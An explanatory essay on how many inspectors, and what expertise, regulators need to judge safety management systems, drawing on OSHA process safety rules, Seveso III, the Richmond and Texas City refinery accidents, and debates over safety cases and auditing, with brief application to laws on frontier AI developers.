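# How many inspectors, and how much expertise, regulators need to judge safety management systems

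## What a regulator judges when it inspects a safety management system

A safety management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures, checks and reviews an organisation uses to find and control its own hazards. Chemical plants, oil platforms, nuclear power stations, railways and airlines run such systems, and the law in the United States, Europe and Canada requires many of them to. A regulator then has to decide whether each company's system works. How many inspectors it needs and what they must know depend on what it wants to find out.

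### A rule about valves and a rule about changes

Most safety management systems include a review of changes, because a plant rarely stays as its designers left it. Fitting a different pump, rewriting the start-up sequence or running a reactor hotter to speed up a batch can undo the designers' control of a hazard.

Since 1992, American law has required employers with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals on site to write and implement a procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The requirement is in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), a standard enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Before any change is made, the procedure must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the operating instructions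 it alters, the time it needs and who must authorise it. Employers must also train affected workers before the altered part of the plant starts up. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

By comparison, the rules for air receivers, the tanks that hold compressed air in workshops and factories, are easy to check. The eCFR's *Compressed Gas and Compressed Air Equipment* requires every receiver to have a readily visible pressure gauge and at least one spring-loaded safety valve, with no other valve between the tank and the safety valve. The safety valves must also keep the pressure from exceeding the tank's permitted maximum by more than 10 percent. An inspector can check most of this by looking at the tank. Checking the 10 percent limit requires reading the ratings and doing a short calculation. An inspector who has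 never visited the factory can do all of this, and two inspectors will nearly always agree.

The rule on changes doesn't specify which pump to buy or what temperature is too high for a reactor. OSHA's filing *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Standard* (2026) describes the whole standard as relying on documented management controls, without specific engineering requirements. So an inspector who asks about the hotter reactor gets a form with a paragraph of technical justification and a signature. Whether the justification is right depends on the chemistry of that particular reactor.

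### Why the difficulty moves to the inspector

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use the term in their title for laws that require a company to plan and manage its own risks, without prescribing specific equipment or results. They sort regulation by the stage of a company's work at which it intervenes. A management rule intervenes first, when the company plans. A rule about safety valves intervenes when the company acts, and a limit on emissions intervenes when it produces its output.

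Rules about equipment suit industries whose plants are alike and change slowly, because one solution fits most of them. Where a government can measure results cheaply, it can regulate the results instead. Neither approach suits chemical accidents, because plants differ greatly and explosions are so rare that a clean record may reflect either good management or luck. A management rule makes the company do the analysis, because it knows far more about its own process than the government does.

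This makes the law much easier to write, because a legislature needs no knowledge of reactors to require that somebody assess a change's effect on safety. But inspecting that assessment does require such knowledge, and Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the conditions that stop a government from prescribing equipment or results also tend to make it hard for the government to recognise good management. Writing more detailed criteria helps only up to a point. Inspectors have no firm test to apply when criteria are vague, and some may drift towards the company's reading of the rules, but very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

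Companies also have reasons to plan poorly or to leave their plans undone. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that chooses first whether to plan properly and then whether to carry out the plan, weighing costs against likely penalties at both points. Sometimes a firm acts largely out of self-interest. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans, and about 80 percent of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some projects anyway. More often, Coglianese and Lazer think, the firm would skimp on both planning and execution. It will then design its plans to save itself money if the regulator cannot judge them, and leave good plans undone if the regulator cannot check execution. To do better, the regulator needs access to the data behind a plan, the technical capacity to tell whether the plan fits the data, and some way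 of checking what happens on site. Even then, the expertise that lets a firm spot a hidden hazard also lets it keep that hazard from the regulator.

### Three questions an inspector can ask

An inspector can ask whether a company's procedure for reviewing changes exists in writing, whether people follow it, and whether it controls the hazard.

Checking that the document exists means reading it against the list in the regulation. A careful generalist can do that at a desk.

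An inspector has to visit the plant to find out whether people follow the procedure for reviewing changes. The inspector compares the approval dates on a sample of completed reviews with the start-up dates, and asks operators what training they had. Changes that were never reviewed are harder to find because there is no form to check. The inspector has to look for them in maintenance orders, purchase records or the pipework, and must understand the design specification well enough to reject a false claim of "replacement in kind".

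What inspectors can judge also depends on whether the process is running when they visit. When the US Food and Drug Administration began checking the hazard plans of fish processors, it visited once a year and picked one product line to examine. Coglianese and Lazer report that in about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork.

To judge whether the review controls the hazard, the inspector has to work through the engineering again. That means checking whether the reaction could run away at the new temperature, whether a relief valve sized for the old conditions is still big enough, and whether several small changes, each harmless when approved, add up to a large one. This work requires a process engineer, or an inspector with much of the same knowledge, and it takes time even when the company cooperates.

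The SM ICG, a group of regulators that includes the American and European aviation agencies, built a similar sequence into its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), which grades each part of a system as present, suitable, operating or effective. "Present" means that the company has documented it. "Suitable" means that it fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks, which an inspector can begin to judge from the documents before the system has run. "Operating" means that people use it and it produces an output, and "effective" means that it achieves the desired outcome and improves safety. For example, a process for reviewing changes is operating if the company assesses the risks and puts controls in place before it decides to go ahead. To be effective, the process must cover every change that may affect safety, take account of changes that accumulate, and include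 follow-up to make sure that each change was made safely.

The evidence an inspector needs depends on the grade. Documents are usually enough for "present", and SM ICG accepts that a regulator can do much of an initial approval at a desk. For "operating", inspectors may need records and face-to-face conversations. The group wants evaluators trained in interviewing, risk management, human factors and safety culture, and acknowledges that their judgements may be subjective. The European regulator's assessment tool uses the same four grades, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

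SM ICG advises inspectors to issue a formal finding if a process is not operating. If the process operates but is not effective, the inspector may offer an observation with suggested improvements, but should not issue a finding. So even where regulators assess whether a system controls the hazard, a judgment that it does not may carry little legal weight.

There is good evidence that having a written safety programme is a poor guide to whether a plant follows it. OSHA told its inspectors in the *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) that refineries and large chemical plants may have extensive written programmes but implement them insufficiently, and instructed them to check practice against the paperwork. An agency that only read documents would have little chance of noticing poor implementation.

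American meat inspection shows that checking whether a plant follows its safety plan and judging whether the plan is sound take different skills. In the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants had to start writing plans that identified where contamination could enter production and how they would control it. The US Department of Agriculture already had inspectors in every plant continuously, so they had enough time on site. But Coglianese and Lazer, citing a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, relate that these inspectors could evaluate only whether a plant carried out its plan, not the plan's design. Few of them knew enough about microbial contamination. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were less than 1 percent of the plants it inspected, so the rate may not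 hold for the rest.

### The laws that create the task

The review of changes is one of fourteen elements in the process safety management standard. The central element is the process hazard analysis, in which a team with engineering and operating experience works out what could go wrong in a process and what would prevent it. The company must update the analysis at least every five years and audit its own compliance at least every three years. The standard does not require OSHA to visit at any set interval.

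The Seveso III Directive, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), covers sites that hold dangerous substances and divides them by quantity into an upper and a lower tier. Upper-tier sites face stricter duties, including submitting a safety report, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the company has its risks under control. Other industries call this a safety case. Inspections must be thorough enough for a "planned and systematic examination" of a site's technical, organisational and managerial systems, and must establish whether the safety report reflects actual conditions. Visits must be no more than one year apart for upper-tier sites and three years apart for lower-tier sites, unless the authority has based its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

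Newer laws apply the same approach to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce severe risks from those models, and developers that sign the accompanying code of practice write a safety framework describing how they will do so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. Developers largely choose their own tests and danger thresholds, much as a chemical company chooses its own safeguards. An official at the EU AI Office, which enforces the European duties, therefore has to judge the same things as a chemical inspector: whether the company follows its framework, and whether following it controls the risk.

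### Coverage, depth and competence

Coverage is the share of regulated sites or companies that an authority inspects in a given period. Depth is the amount of work in one inspection, measured by inspector-days (one inspector working for one day) and the specialist skills used. Competence is the knowledge and experience an inspector needs to answer a particular question about a particular kind of site. OSHA grades its inspectors by competence on three levels. Inspectors at the lowest level may check matters such as training and the permits for welding near a hazardous process. To check reviews of changes, an inspector must have completed two specialist courses and taken part in at least three earlier inspections under the standard.

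The more thoroughly inspectors examine each site, the fewer sites they have time to visit. OSHA's original method for enforcing the standard was an open-ended inspection of a company's whole programme. It used so many resources that the agency planned only a limited number each year, and according to OSHA very few took place. A pilot programme in 2009 tried a narrower method. In the current version, inspectors select one or more units of a plant and work through a set list of questions. The agency reached more sites with fewer resources per visit, but inspectors may miss a weakness elsewhere in the plant unless they see enough to justify widening the inspection. In January 2024 OSHA issued new guidance that omitted the checklist for the older method, the National Law Review reported.

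For planned inspections, the visits that a regulator schedules itself, simple arithmetic connects these quantities to staff numbers:

inspectors needed = (sites × visits per year × inspector-days per visit) ÷ inspection days one inspector can work in a year

The last number is much smaller than the number of working days in a year, because leave, training, legal work and accident investigations also take up working days. Preparation and report-writing can be counted as part of the visit or deducted from the inspector's year, but not both.

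A hypothetical authority regulates 300 sites, and each of its inspectors can spend 100 days a year on planned inspections. In a light visit, two inspectors spend two and a half days reading documents and sampling practice, for a total of 5 inspector-days. In a deep visit, four inspectors spend a working week tracing selected changes back to the engineering, for a total of 20 inspector-days.

| Invented schedule | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors needed |
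|---|---|---|
| Light visit every three years | 500 | 5 |
| Light visit every year | 1,500 | 15 |
| Deep visit every three years | 2,000 | 20 |
| Deep visit every year | 6,000 | 60 |

The same 300 sites need 5 inspectors or 60, depending on how often the authority goes and what it wants to know.

An authority can also have enough inspectors in total but too few with a particular skill. Suppose it hires 20 inspectors to make 100 deep visits a year, so that each site is visited every three years, and each visit needs 8 days from someone who can judge process chemistry. If only 4 of the 20 can do that, they have 400 days a year between them, enough for 50 visits. The authority then reaches each site only once in six years, even though it has as many inspectors as the formula gives. It has to run the calculation separately for each scarce skill.

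## Four views on how much expertise the state needs

People disagree about whether a government should pay for 5 inspectors or 60. Nearly everyone accepts that companies know more about their own hazards than any regulator does. Some conclude that the state must hire people who know almost as much. Others would leave most of the checking to private auditors. A third group would rely on information from inside the companies, and a fourth would test the machinery instead of judging management. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and most of the debate was about oil and chemicals, before anyone applied it to AI.

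### Public experts who can argue with the company

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, used the fire to examine how California supervised its refineries. Its report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (May 2014 version), makes the fullest case for public experts.

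The Board's staff had studied Britain and Australia, where an offshore operator must persuade the regulator with a safety case before operating. They wrote that without independent and competent examination, a safety case becomes "a meaningless document" for controlling risk. In their view, inspectors must be capable of "interacting as equals with company risk managers", and the regulator's overall knowledge must at least match the industry's. This standard is very demanding because the industry's knowledge includes that of every specialist the company can hire.

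The argument for this view is that much of an inspector's work is persuasion. Former staff of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), told the Board that inspectors have to encourage companies to make improvements they may not want. A company's engineers can dismiss an inspector who doesn't follow their calculations. The engineers also need to trust that the regulator's advice and citations are technically right. HSE staff told the Board that industry values competent regulators for this reason, though this is the regulators' own account of what industry thinks.

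The Richmond case illustrates what the inspector and the company would argue about. The pipe had thinned through sulfidation, a reaction between hot steel and the sulfur compounds in crude oil. Chevron's technical staff had recommended a more resistant steel. In a 2006 review of changes, Chevron limited the upgrade to a small section, and the piece that later burst stayed in service. Chevron also reviewed a switch to higher-sulfur crude without thoroughly assessing how the sulfur would affect that piping. In its 2009 hazard analysis, the company listed safeguards such as suitable metals and a maintenance programme, but did not evaluate whether they worked or identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak.

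So the paperwork existed, but an inspector who knew refinery corrosion might have asked why the upgrade stopped where it did. Two Board investigators told state legislators in 2013 that California had about seven process safety inspectors, only one of them a chemical engineer (*Testimony of Don Holmstrom and Dan Tillema, P.E., U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). But they also pointed out that the rules gave inspectors no power to cite Chevron for an ineffective review of changes. Chevron only had to conduct the review and carry out whatever it had agreed to do, so even a better-qualified inspector with a good argument would have had no legal means of forcing it to do more.

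Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, treats expertise and legal power as joint requirements. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) lists five features of a working safety case regime. He thinks the United States has two of them, a duty on companies to manage hazards systematically and a role for employees, but lacks the other three: a duty to make a case to the regulator, a competent and independent regulator to hear it, and a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable.

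The general duty matters because it lets a court decide a case on its engineering merits. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, OSHA proposed $87 million in additional fines. One dispute was over existing relief valves that did not meet a practice recommended by the industry's association. BP answered that the practice was not mandatory and that most American refineries did not comply with it either. Hopkins argues that under a general duty, a court would have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable, and BP could not have defended itself by saying the practice was only recommended.

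Hopkins thinks many governments have made a serious error by passing a safety case law and assuming it was enough. Regulators then end up approving safety cases without real scrutiny. In the regime he describes, an inspector takes the safety case to the site and works through it, often using a bowtie diagram. The diagram has a dangerous event, such as a gas release, in the middle. On one side are its causes and the controls that should prevent it, and on the other are its consequences and the controls that should limit them. The inspector checks whether each control is in place and works as intended, which takes a sophisticated understanding of how accidents happen. Hopkins, like the Board, wants regulators who can talk to company risk managers as equals, and he accepts that governments would have to pay them much more than they usually pay inspectors.

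Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and opposed safety cases for the United States. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list exchange with other engineers, Leveson (2014) asked where regulators would find experts to judge safety cases and whether those experts would work for government wages. She knew few people who could do the job well and did not count herself among them. A European regulator had told her that his industry's systems were now too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted the companies' calculations of the probability of failure. When she asked how his staff could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

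Leveson also thinks that people who review an argument that a system is safe have the same confirmation bias as the people who wrote it. This objection is harder for the Board to answer than the one about wages, because better-paid engineers may be just as biased.

Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, agreed with Leveson about competence but not about the cause. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he called the lack of competence a huge problem that exists with or without safety cases, since any safety analysis is only as good as its review. Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated safety cases in Britain and helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, rebutted Leveson's longer paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He explained that companies choose the content of a safety case but the regulator scrutinises it. This is true of the law, but it doesn't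 answer Leveson's doubt that regulators can do the scrutinising.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board split over the safety case. In January 2014 two members voted to postpone the staff's recommendation, although one of them, Beth Rosenberg, was "90 percent sure" she wanted a change of regime, KQED reported. The version the members approved that November asked California to strengthen its existing process safety rules. They still wanted more thorough inspections by a "technically qualified regulator", according to the Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). The demand for expertise therefore doesn't depend on adopting the British safety case system.

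### Private auditors with a public supervisor

Many of the experts Leveson thinks governments can't hire already work in engineering consultancies, certification firms and insurance companies. In *Third-Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation* (2002), Howard Kunreuther, Patrick McNulty and Yong Kang proposed having such experts inspect American chemical plants. They argued that private inspections combined with insurance would convince many companies to manage their risks properly, because an insurer has its own money at stake and can charge safer plants lower premiums. The government could then concentrate on the companies that didn't take part.

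Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield went further in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, and could pay for the technical staff this requires. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that was too lenient with its clients.

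Britain gives outside specialists a smaller role. Offshore companies there must have an independent and competent person verify that safety-critical equipment is suitable and remains so. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a panel that included Geoffrey Maitland of Imperial College London reviewed the British regime and commended this independent verification, especially of well design.

Using outside auditors appeals to governments because they need fewer inspectors of their own. In the example of the authority with 300 sites, a deep visit to every site every year took 6,000 inspector-days, or 60 inspectors. If outside auditors make those visits and the authority repeats one in ten as a check, it needs 600 inspector-days, or 6 inspectors. The companies pay for the outside audits, but the audits still require about 60 people with the skills to do them. The 6 public inspectors also have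 to be able to recognise a poor audit by a well-paid specialist, so a smaller staff may need to be more expert.

Opponents accept outside auditors as helpers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote approvingly of their use in Britain and Australia, but said their inspections do not replace rigorous inspections by the regulator. Part of the worry is that an auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to find few problems. Researchers have run experiments to measure how much this affects what auditors report.

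The other worry is that an outsider may produce reassurance that nobody inside questions. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, traced the accident to 30-year-old design flaws that a safety case should have caught. The military had outsourced that safety case in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave recounts in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the work produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. His inquiry also criticised QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser.

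Hopkins uses the same crash to argue for a public regulator. The Air Force approved the safety case internally, at a "customer acceptance conference", and never had to defend it to an outside authority. Both readings fit, because the Nimrod's safety analysis was outsourced and no external regulator reviewed it. Supporters of licensed auditors under close public supervision can fairly say that the supervision was missing. The crash is better evidence against hiring a contractor and trusting the result, but a government short of money may well end up doing that.

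### A small office that relies on information

A different design assumes that people inside a company usually know about its worst problems, so the state can focus on getting them to report those problems. California's law on frontier AI comes close to this design. It relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and civil penalties, and has no programme of regular inspections.

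Richmond also supports this view. In September 2009 Chevron's in-house technology company wrote a memo recommending inspection of every component in piping at risk of sulfidation. The refinery did not carry out the recommendation, and Holmstrom and Tillema found that neither the county nor the state regulator knew of the memo. Workers had also raised concerns about corrosion after earlier leaks. A junior official who had read the memo would have known more about the pipe than an expert who had not. A duty to disclose such warnings, or a safe way for employees to report them, might have helped a regulator of any size.

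Another view is that frequent government audits make companies lazy. After Deepwater Horizon, American offshore operators had to run safety management systems for the first time. Weaver (2014), in *The Role of the Regulator*, describes the purpose as holding each company accountable for identifying and minimising its own major hazards. James Watson, who directed the offshore regulator, said it would deliberately carry out "very few audits" itself. He feared that if companies relied on the government, they would let it do some of the management for them. "The last thing we want to do is manage these companies," he said. Hopkins, who quotes the remarks, took them as a sign that the agency did not intend to engage with companies in the way a safety case regime requires.

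A small office still has to decide where to send its few inspectors, and the advocates of public experts do not object to targeting. Holmstrom and Tillema want companies to report indicators of how well they control major hazards, so that the regulator can focus its audits on the weakest. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which runs a separate programme for preventing chemical accidents, classes a site as high-risk if a worst-case release could affect more than 100,000 people, if it scores high on an index of its chemicals, or if it has had a significant release in the past five years. If the authority with 300 sites inspects only its riskiest 30 in depth each year, it again needs 6 inspectors. Unlike under supervised auditing, no inspector or auditor visits the other 270.

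This approach depends on picking the right 30. For years OSHA chose targets by their rates of injury and illness. Jordan Barab, its deputy head, acknowledged in 2010 that this was clearly inadequate for refineries. A refinery can have a low injury rate while its pipes are wearing through, because the rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and back strains.

Leaks are a more relevant warning, and British offshore companies reported more than 4,000 releases of oil and gas between 1992 and 2013. But according to a study that HSE commissioned in 1999, accident totals also change with companies' attitudes to reporting. A company that reports every small leak can look more dangerous than one that doesn't, and companies have a reason not to report leaks if doing so leads to inspections.

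A good list also doesn't help an office too small to work through it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general that more than half of the high-risk sites had never been inspected or audited, ten years after the programme began. The Board's investigators also object to the reliance on penalties. They describe an American system in which a company has a default right to operate and faces penalties when it has an accident or otherwise draws negative attention from regulators. If a hazard might kill hundreds of people once in fifty years, regulators may not fine the company until after those deaths.

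Disclosure doesn't remove the need for expertise either. Someone at the regulator has to understand why a memo about sulfidation is urgent, or judge whether the danger threshold in an AI developer's safety framework is sensible. People who dislike safety cases don't necessarily want a small state. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* attacked the British model as self-regulation, but said Congress should fund the offshore regulators adequately and move them to an agency with a mission to "crack down on bad actors".

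### Testing equipment, models and results

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, wrote the best-known account of the doubts about judging management. In the 1980s and 1990s, British institutions began to audit medicine, teaching, the environment and many other things as well as finances. In *The Audit Society*, Power traces this to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver.

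He argues, roughly, that an auditor can't examine everything an organisation does, so examines the organisation's own system for controlling itself. The organisation learns what auditors look for and arranges its work to leave the right records. The auditor then finds the records in order, which reassures people whether or not the work has improved. He adds that nobody has a good independent measure of whether an audit was effective, so when an audit fails, people usually demand more or stricter auditing.

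A safety management system is an obvious candidate for this criticism because it is a system of internal control, so an inspector who examines it is checking the company's own checks. Safety researchers have found similar faults in practice. Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) described Australian audits of health and safety management in which paperwork was produced for its own sake, scoring was a problem, and auditors lacked independence or competence. According to a summary by Bateman on the forum of *Safeguard*, a New Zealand safety magazine, Ben Hutchinson's research found that audits were poor at picking up the weak signals that precede a disaster and served more to reassure.

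These critics want to look more directly at the dangerous work. Comcare, Australia's federal workplace safety regulator, hosted a talk called *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*. The title distinguishes protecting people doing a job from the meetings, forms and audits carried out in the name of safety. The speaker began by saying he hoped everyone could agree that the environment in which people work, including its capital equipment, matters. A teacher faces different and probably smaller hazards than a worker on a North Sea rig, however good either employer's paperwork is.

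Leveson would rely on prescriptive rules based on past accidents, which she says take fewer people to enforce. She points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's programme for keeping its submarines watertight have excellent safety records without using safety cases. The equivalent for an AI company would be an official testing the model by trying to get instructions for a weapon out of it. The official would spend little time on whether the developer's safety committee follows its own procedures.

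Aviation's record, however, can't show that detailed technical rules would be enough by themselves, because its regulators enforce such rules and also grade airlines' safety management systems. Power is more cautious than some of the people who cite him. In 1994, when he published his first pamphlet on the subject, he wrote in The Independent that audits, "often very demanding ones", were needed because without strict external oversight there were strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. He objected to a narrow kind of audit that displaced other forms of accountability. In *The Audit Society – Second Thoughts*, Power (2000) accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon.

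Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) note in *How audits fail according to accident investigations* that there is still comparatively little research on how well safety auditing performs, despite how much organisations rely on it. Ten years earlier, Rae had written that any safety analysis is only as good as its review. Finding that many audits are shallow does not show that a skilled inspector with enough time would fail, and it is compatible with wanting better audits.

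Testing is also difficult because, as Coglianese and Lazer identified, plants differ greatly and disasters are rare. A thickness measurement in the right place on the Richmond pipe would have exposed the danger without anyone judging Chevron's management. But a refinery has an enormous number of places to measure, and choosing them and acting on a bad reading are management tasks. An industry document on sulfidation suggested, but did not require, inspecting every component of vulnerable piping.

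A test also shows only the plant's condition on one day. If the company raises the temperature or buys a different crude the following month, it has to catch any resulting problem in its own review of the change. The same applies to an AI developer that alters a model after an official has tested it.

### Where they disagree about the facts

Some of this dispute is about how far a government should intrude on a business. Much of the rest is about questions that evidence could settle, such as how many sites a regulator can reach. *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported one inspector for every 3 offshore installations in Britain and one for every 56 in the United States. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later gave nearly the same British figure, roughly 105 inspectors for about 300 installations. Leveson put Britain at about one inspector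 per rig, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. Her American figure of about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations is close to the newspaper's.

The United States would need almost 1,200 offshore inspectors to match the British ratio of one inspector to three installations. The true gap in workload is smaller, because many American installations are small platforms with no permanent crew. Leveson still concludes from such figures that the country would never hire enough people and that a safety case regime would eventually provide no adequate oversight. The Board saw similar shortages in California and concluded that the state should pay for a larger and better-qualified staff.

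It is also unclear how much an inspector's skill adds beyond the time spent inspecting. Between 2006 and the Richmond fire, California's inspectors made three planned process safety inspections of the refinery. These took a total of 150 inspector-hours, or about 50 each, and none led to a citation or a fine. Holmstrom and Tillema report that inspections in a federal refinery programme from 2007 to 2011 took roughly 1,000 hours each and found 11.2 violations on average. The federal inspections found far more, but they were twenty times as long and followed a detailed list of questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from expertise. The Board would need better evidence to support its belief that inspectors must match the industry's knowledge.

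The critics of auditing and the advocates of public experts disagree most sharply about whether inspectors detect weak management before an accident. Investigations of disasters are a poor guide, because they cover only cases where inspectors had already failed. National accident rates are not much better. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon found that deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones between 2004 and 2009, though many of the same companies operated in both. Leveson warns against attributing such differences to regulation, since technology and culture also differ, and Britain's good safety record began about a century before safety cases. Hopkins concedes that a study for HSE in 2006 found no direct evidence that Britain's onshore regime was reducing the risk of major accidents, though the researchers had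 not expected to find any because such accidents are so rare. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, much of it from people who worked in these regimes. Research that compares what inspectors found with what later happened at the same sites would be more persuasive.

Leveson is probably too pessimistic about whether governments can hire the experts at all. The Board points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal agency that oversees American nuclear weapons sites. Virtually all of its technical staff have a master's degree in a technical subject, and about a quarter have a doctorate. So the American government can recruit such people when it decides to. But this agency is small and has few sites to watch, so its success is little evidence that regulators could find the hundreds of inspectors that offshore drilling would need, or compete with AI companies for researchers.

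The remaining disagreement is whether outsiders can replace public inspectors. Britain's offshore regime uses both independent verifiers and a large public inspectorate, so it can't show whether the verifiers would be enough on their own. Useful comparisons would keep the sites the same and vary who selects the auditor, who pays, and how often a public inspector goes back to check the auditor's work.

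## How many hazardous plants American inspectors reach

OSHA had 629 inspectors on 30 September 2025, down from 812 a year earlier and 892 in 2022, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*. Twenty-two state programmes also inspect private employers, and OSHA expected the federal and state total to be about 1,720 in 2026. Its website had earlier listed about 1,850. The Labor Department's inspector general, quoted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*, puts the 2026 figure at about one inspector for every 84,000 workers.

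Chemical hazards are a small part of these inspectors' work. They also inspect warehouses, shipyards and workshops, and about half of all federal inspections are in construction.

### Planned inspections and the staff cuts

A regulator that wants to find weak safety management before an accident depends mainly on planned inspections, because its other inspections respond to accidents and complaints. In the table, the staff numbers come from Business Insurance, the inspection numbers up to 2025 from OSHA's enforcement summary, and the targets for 2026 and 2027 from OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

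| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Federal inspectors at year end | Federal inspections | Planned inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 892 | 31,820 | 14,081 |
| 2023 | 878 | 34,221 | 15,844 |
| 2024 | 812 | 34,625 | 17,170 |
| 2025 | 629 | 30,273 | 13,962 |
| 2026 (target) | not given | 20,855 | not given |
| 2027 (target) | not given | 22,040 | about 4,400 to 6,600 |

The 2027 figure is a range because OSHA expects only 20 to 30 percent of that year's inspections to be planned. If that happens, planned inspections will have fallen by 61 to 74 percent since 2024, compared with 36 percent for all inspections.

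Planned visits fall faster because the other work has deadlines. OSHA aims to start 98 percent of its investigations of deaths and catastrophes within one working day, and it has to respond to most complaints within a week. It has no obligation to visit a particular refinery in a given year. When staff leave, the amount of urgent work stays the same, so it takes a larger share of the remaining inspectors' time. OSHA acknowledges in its budget that severe injury reports may have this effect.

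OSHA could make up for fewer inspections with deeper ones. It keeps an index that credits inspectors for time spent on complex cases. In 2025 the agency scored 83,615 on this index against a goal of 60,122, even though it missed its target for the number of inspections. But its goal for 2026 is only 41,069, so under OSHA's plan both coverage and depth decline.

Staffing may recover. David Keeling, the head of OSHA, told Democratic senators that he aims to fill 180 vacant inspector posts, according to Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*. But the administration's budget request would cut the enforcement staff, a wider group than the inspectors, from 1,176 to 1,072, and would move 39 of the 104 lost posts into advising employers. Congress may not agree to this, as it appropriated $629 million for the whole agency for 2026 when the administration had requested $582 million.

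### An uncertain number of sites and an unpublished number of visits

In January 2026 OSHA estimated that the process safety management standard covers 8,970 existing sites. The estimate leaves out California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had similar rules before the federal standard existed.

The figure of 8,970 sites is an estimate because OSHA has no full list of the sites it regulates. It starts from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database of plants with dangerous chemicals, which yields about 6,000 sites in the highest of the EPA's three programme levels. OSHA's technical staff then add percentages for plants that the database misses. For example, they add 25 percent for flammable liquids, because OSHA's rule covers some liquids that the EPA's rule doesn't. About a third of the estimated total comes from these additions.

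The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, told OSHA that the database was a poor guide because the two rules take effect at different quantities of chemicals. OSHA replied that it knew of no better source. California's figures give some reason to think the council is right. The database lists 848 sites across the three excluded states, but in 2012 California's regulator was responsible for nearly 1,700 process safety sites in that state alone. The comparison is loose because California's rule may cover more plants than the federal one.

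OSHA doesn't publish the number of planned process safety inspections in its general statistics. Its instruction for chemical plants gives each region a yearly quota, but the numbers are on an internal website.

SAFTENG's *OSHA Compliance Report* lists 264 inspections in chemical manufacturing in fiscal 2025. OSHA's instruction reserves about 45 percent of planned process safety inspections for that industry, leaving refineries aside. If all 264 had been planned process safety inspections, there would have been about 590 across all industries. That would be roughly one inspection a year for every fifteen sites, or one per site every fifteen years.

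The true wait is probably longer, because inspectors also visit chemical companies after accidents and complaints, and many visits have nothing to do with process safety. If 46 percent of the 264 visits were planned, the same share as in OSHA's work as a whole, the wait would be over thirty years. The wait could also be shorter than estimated, since the 264 may leave out visits that produced no citation, and state agencies are responsible for some of the sites. The estimate is too rough to distinguish fifteen years from thirty, but the wait is far longer than the one or three years between visits in the Seveso III Directive.

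Hazardous plants nevertheless get far more attention than the average American workplace. The union federation AFL-CIO calculated in 2026 that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. Critics of OSHA often use this kind of figure, but it is a poor guide to how often refineries are inspected, because it includes every office and shop, and nobody proposes sending inspectors to all of those.

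### Texas City and the refinery programme

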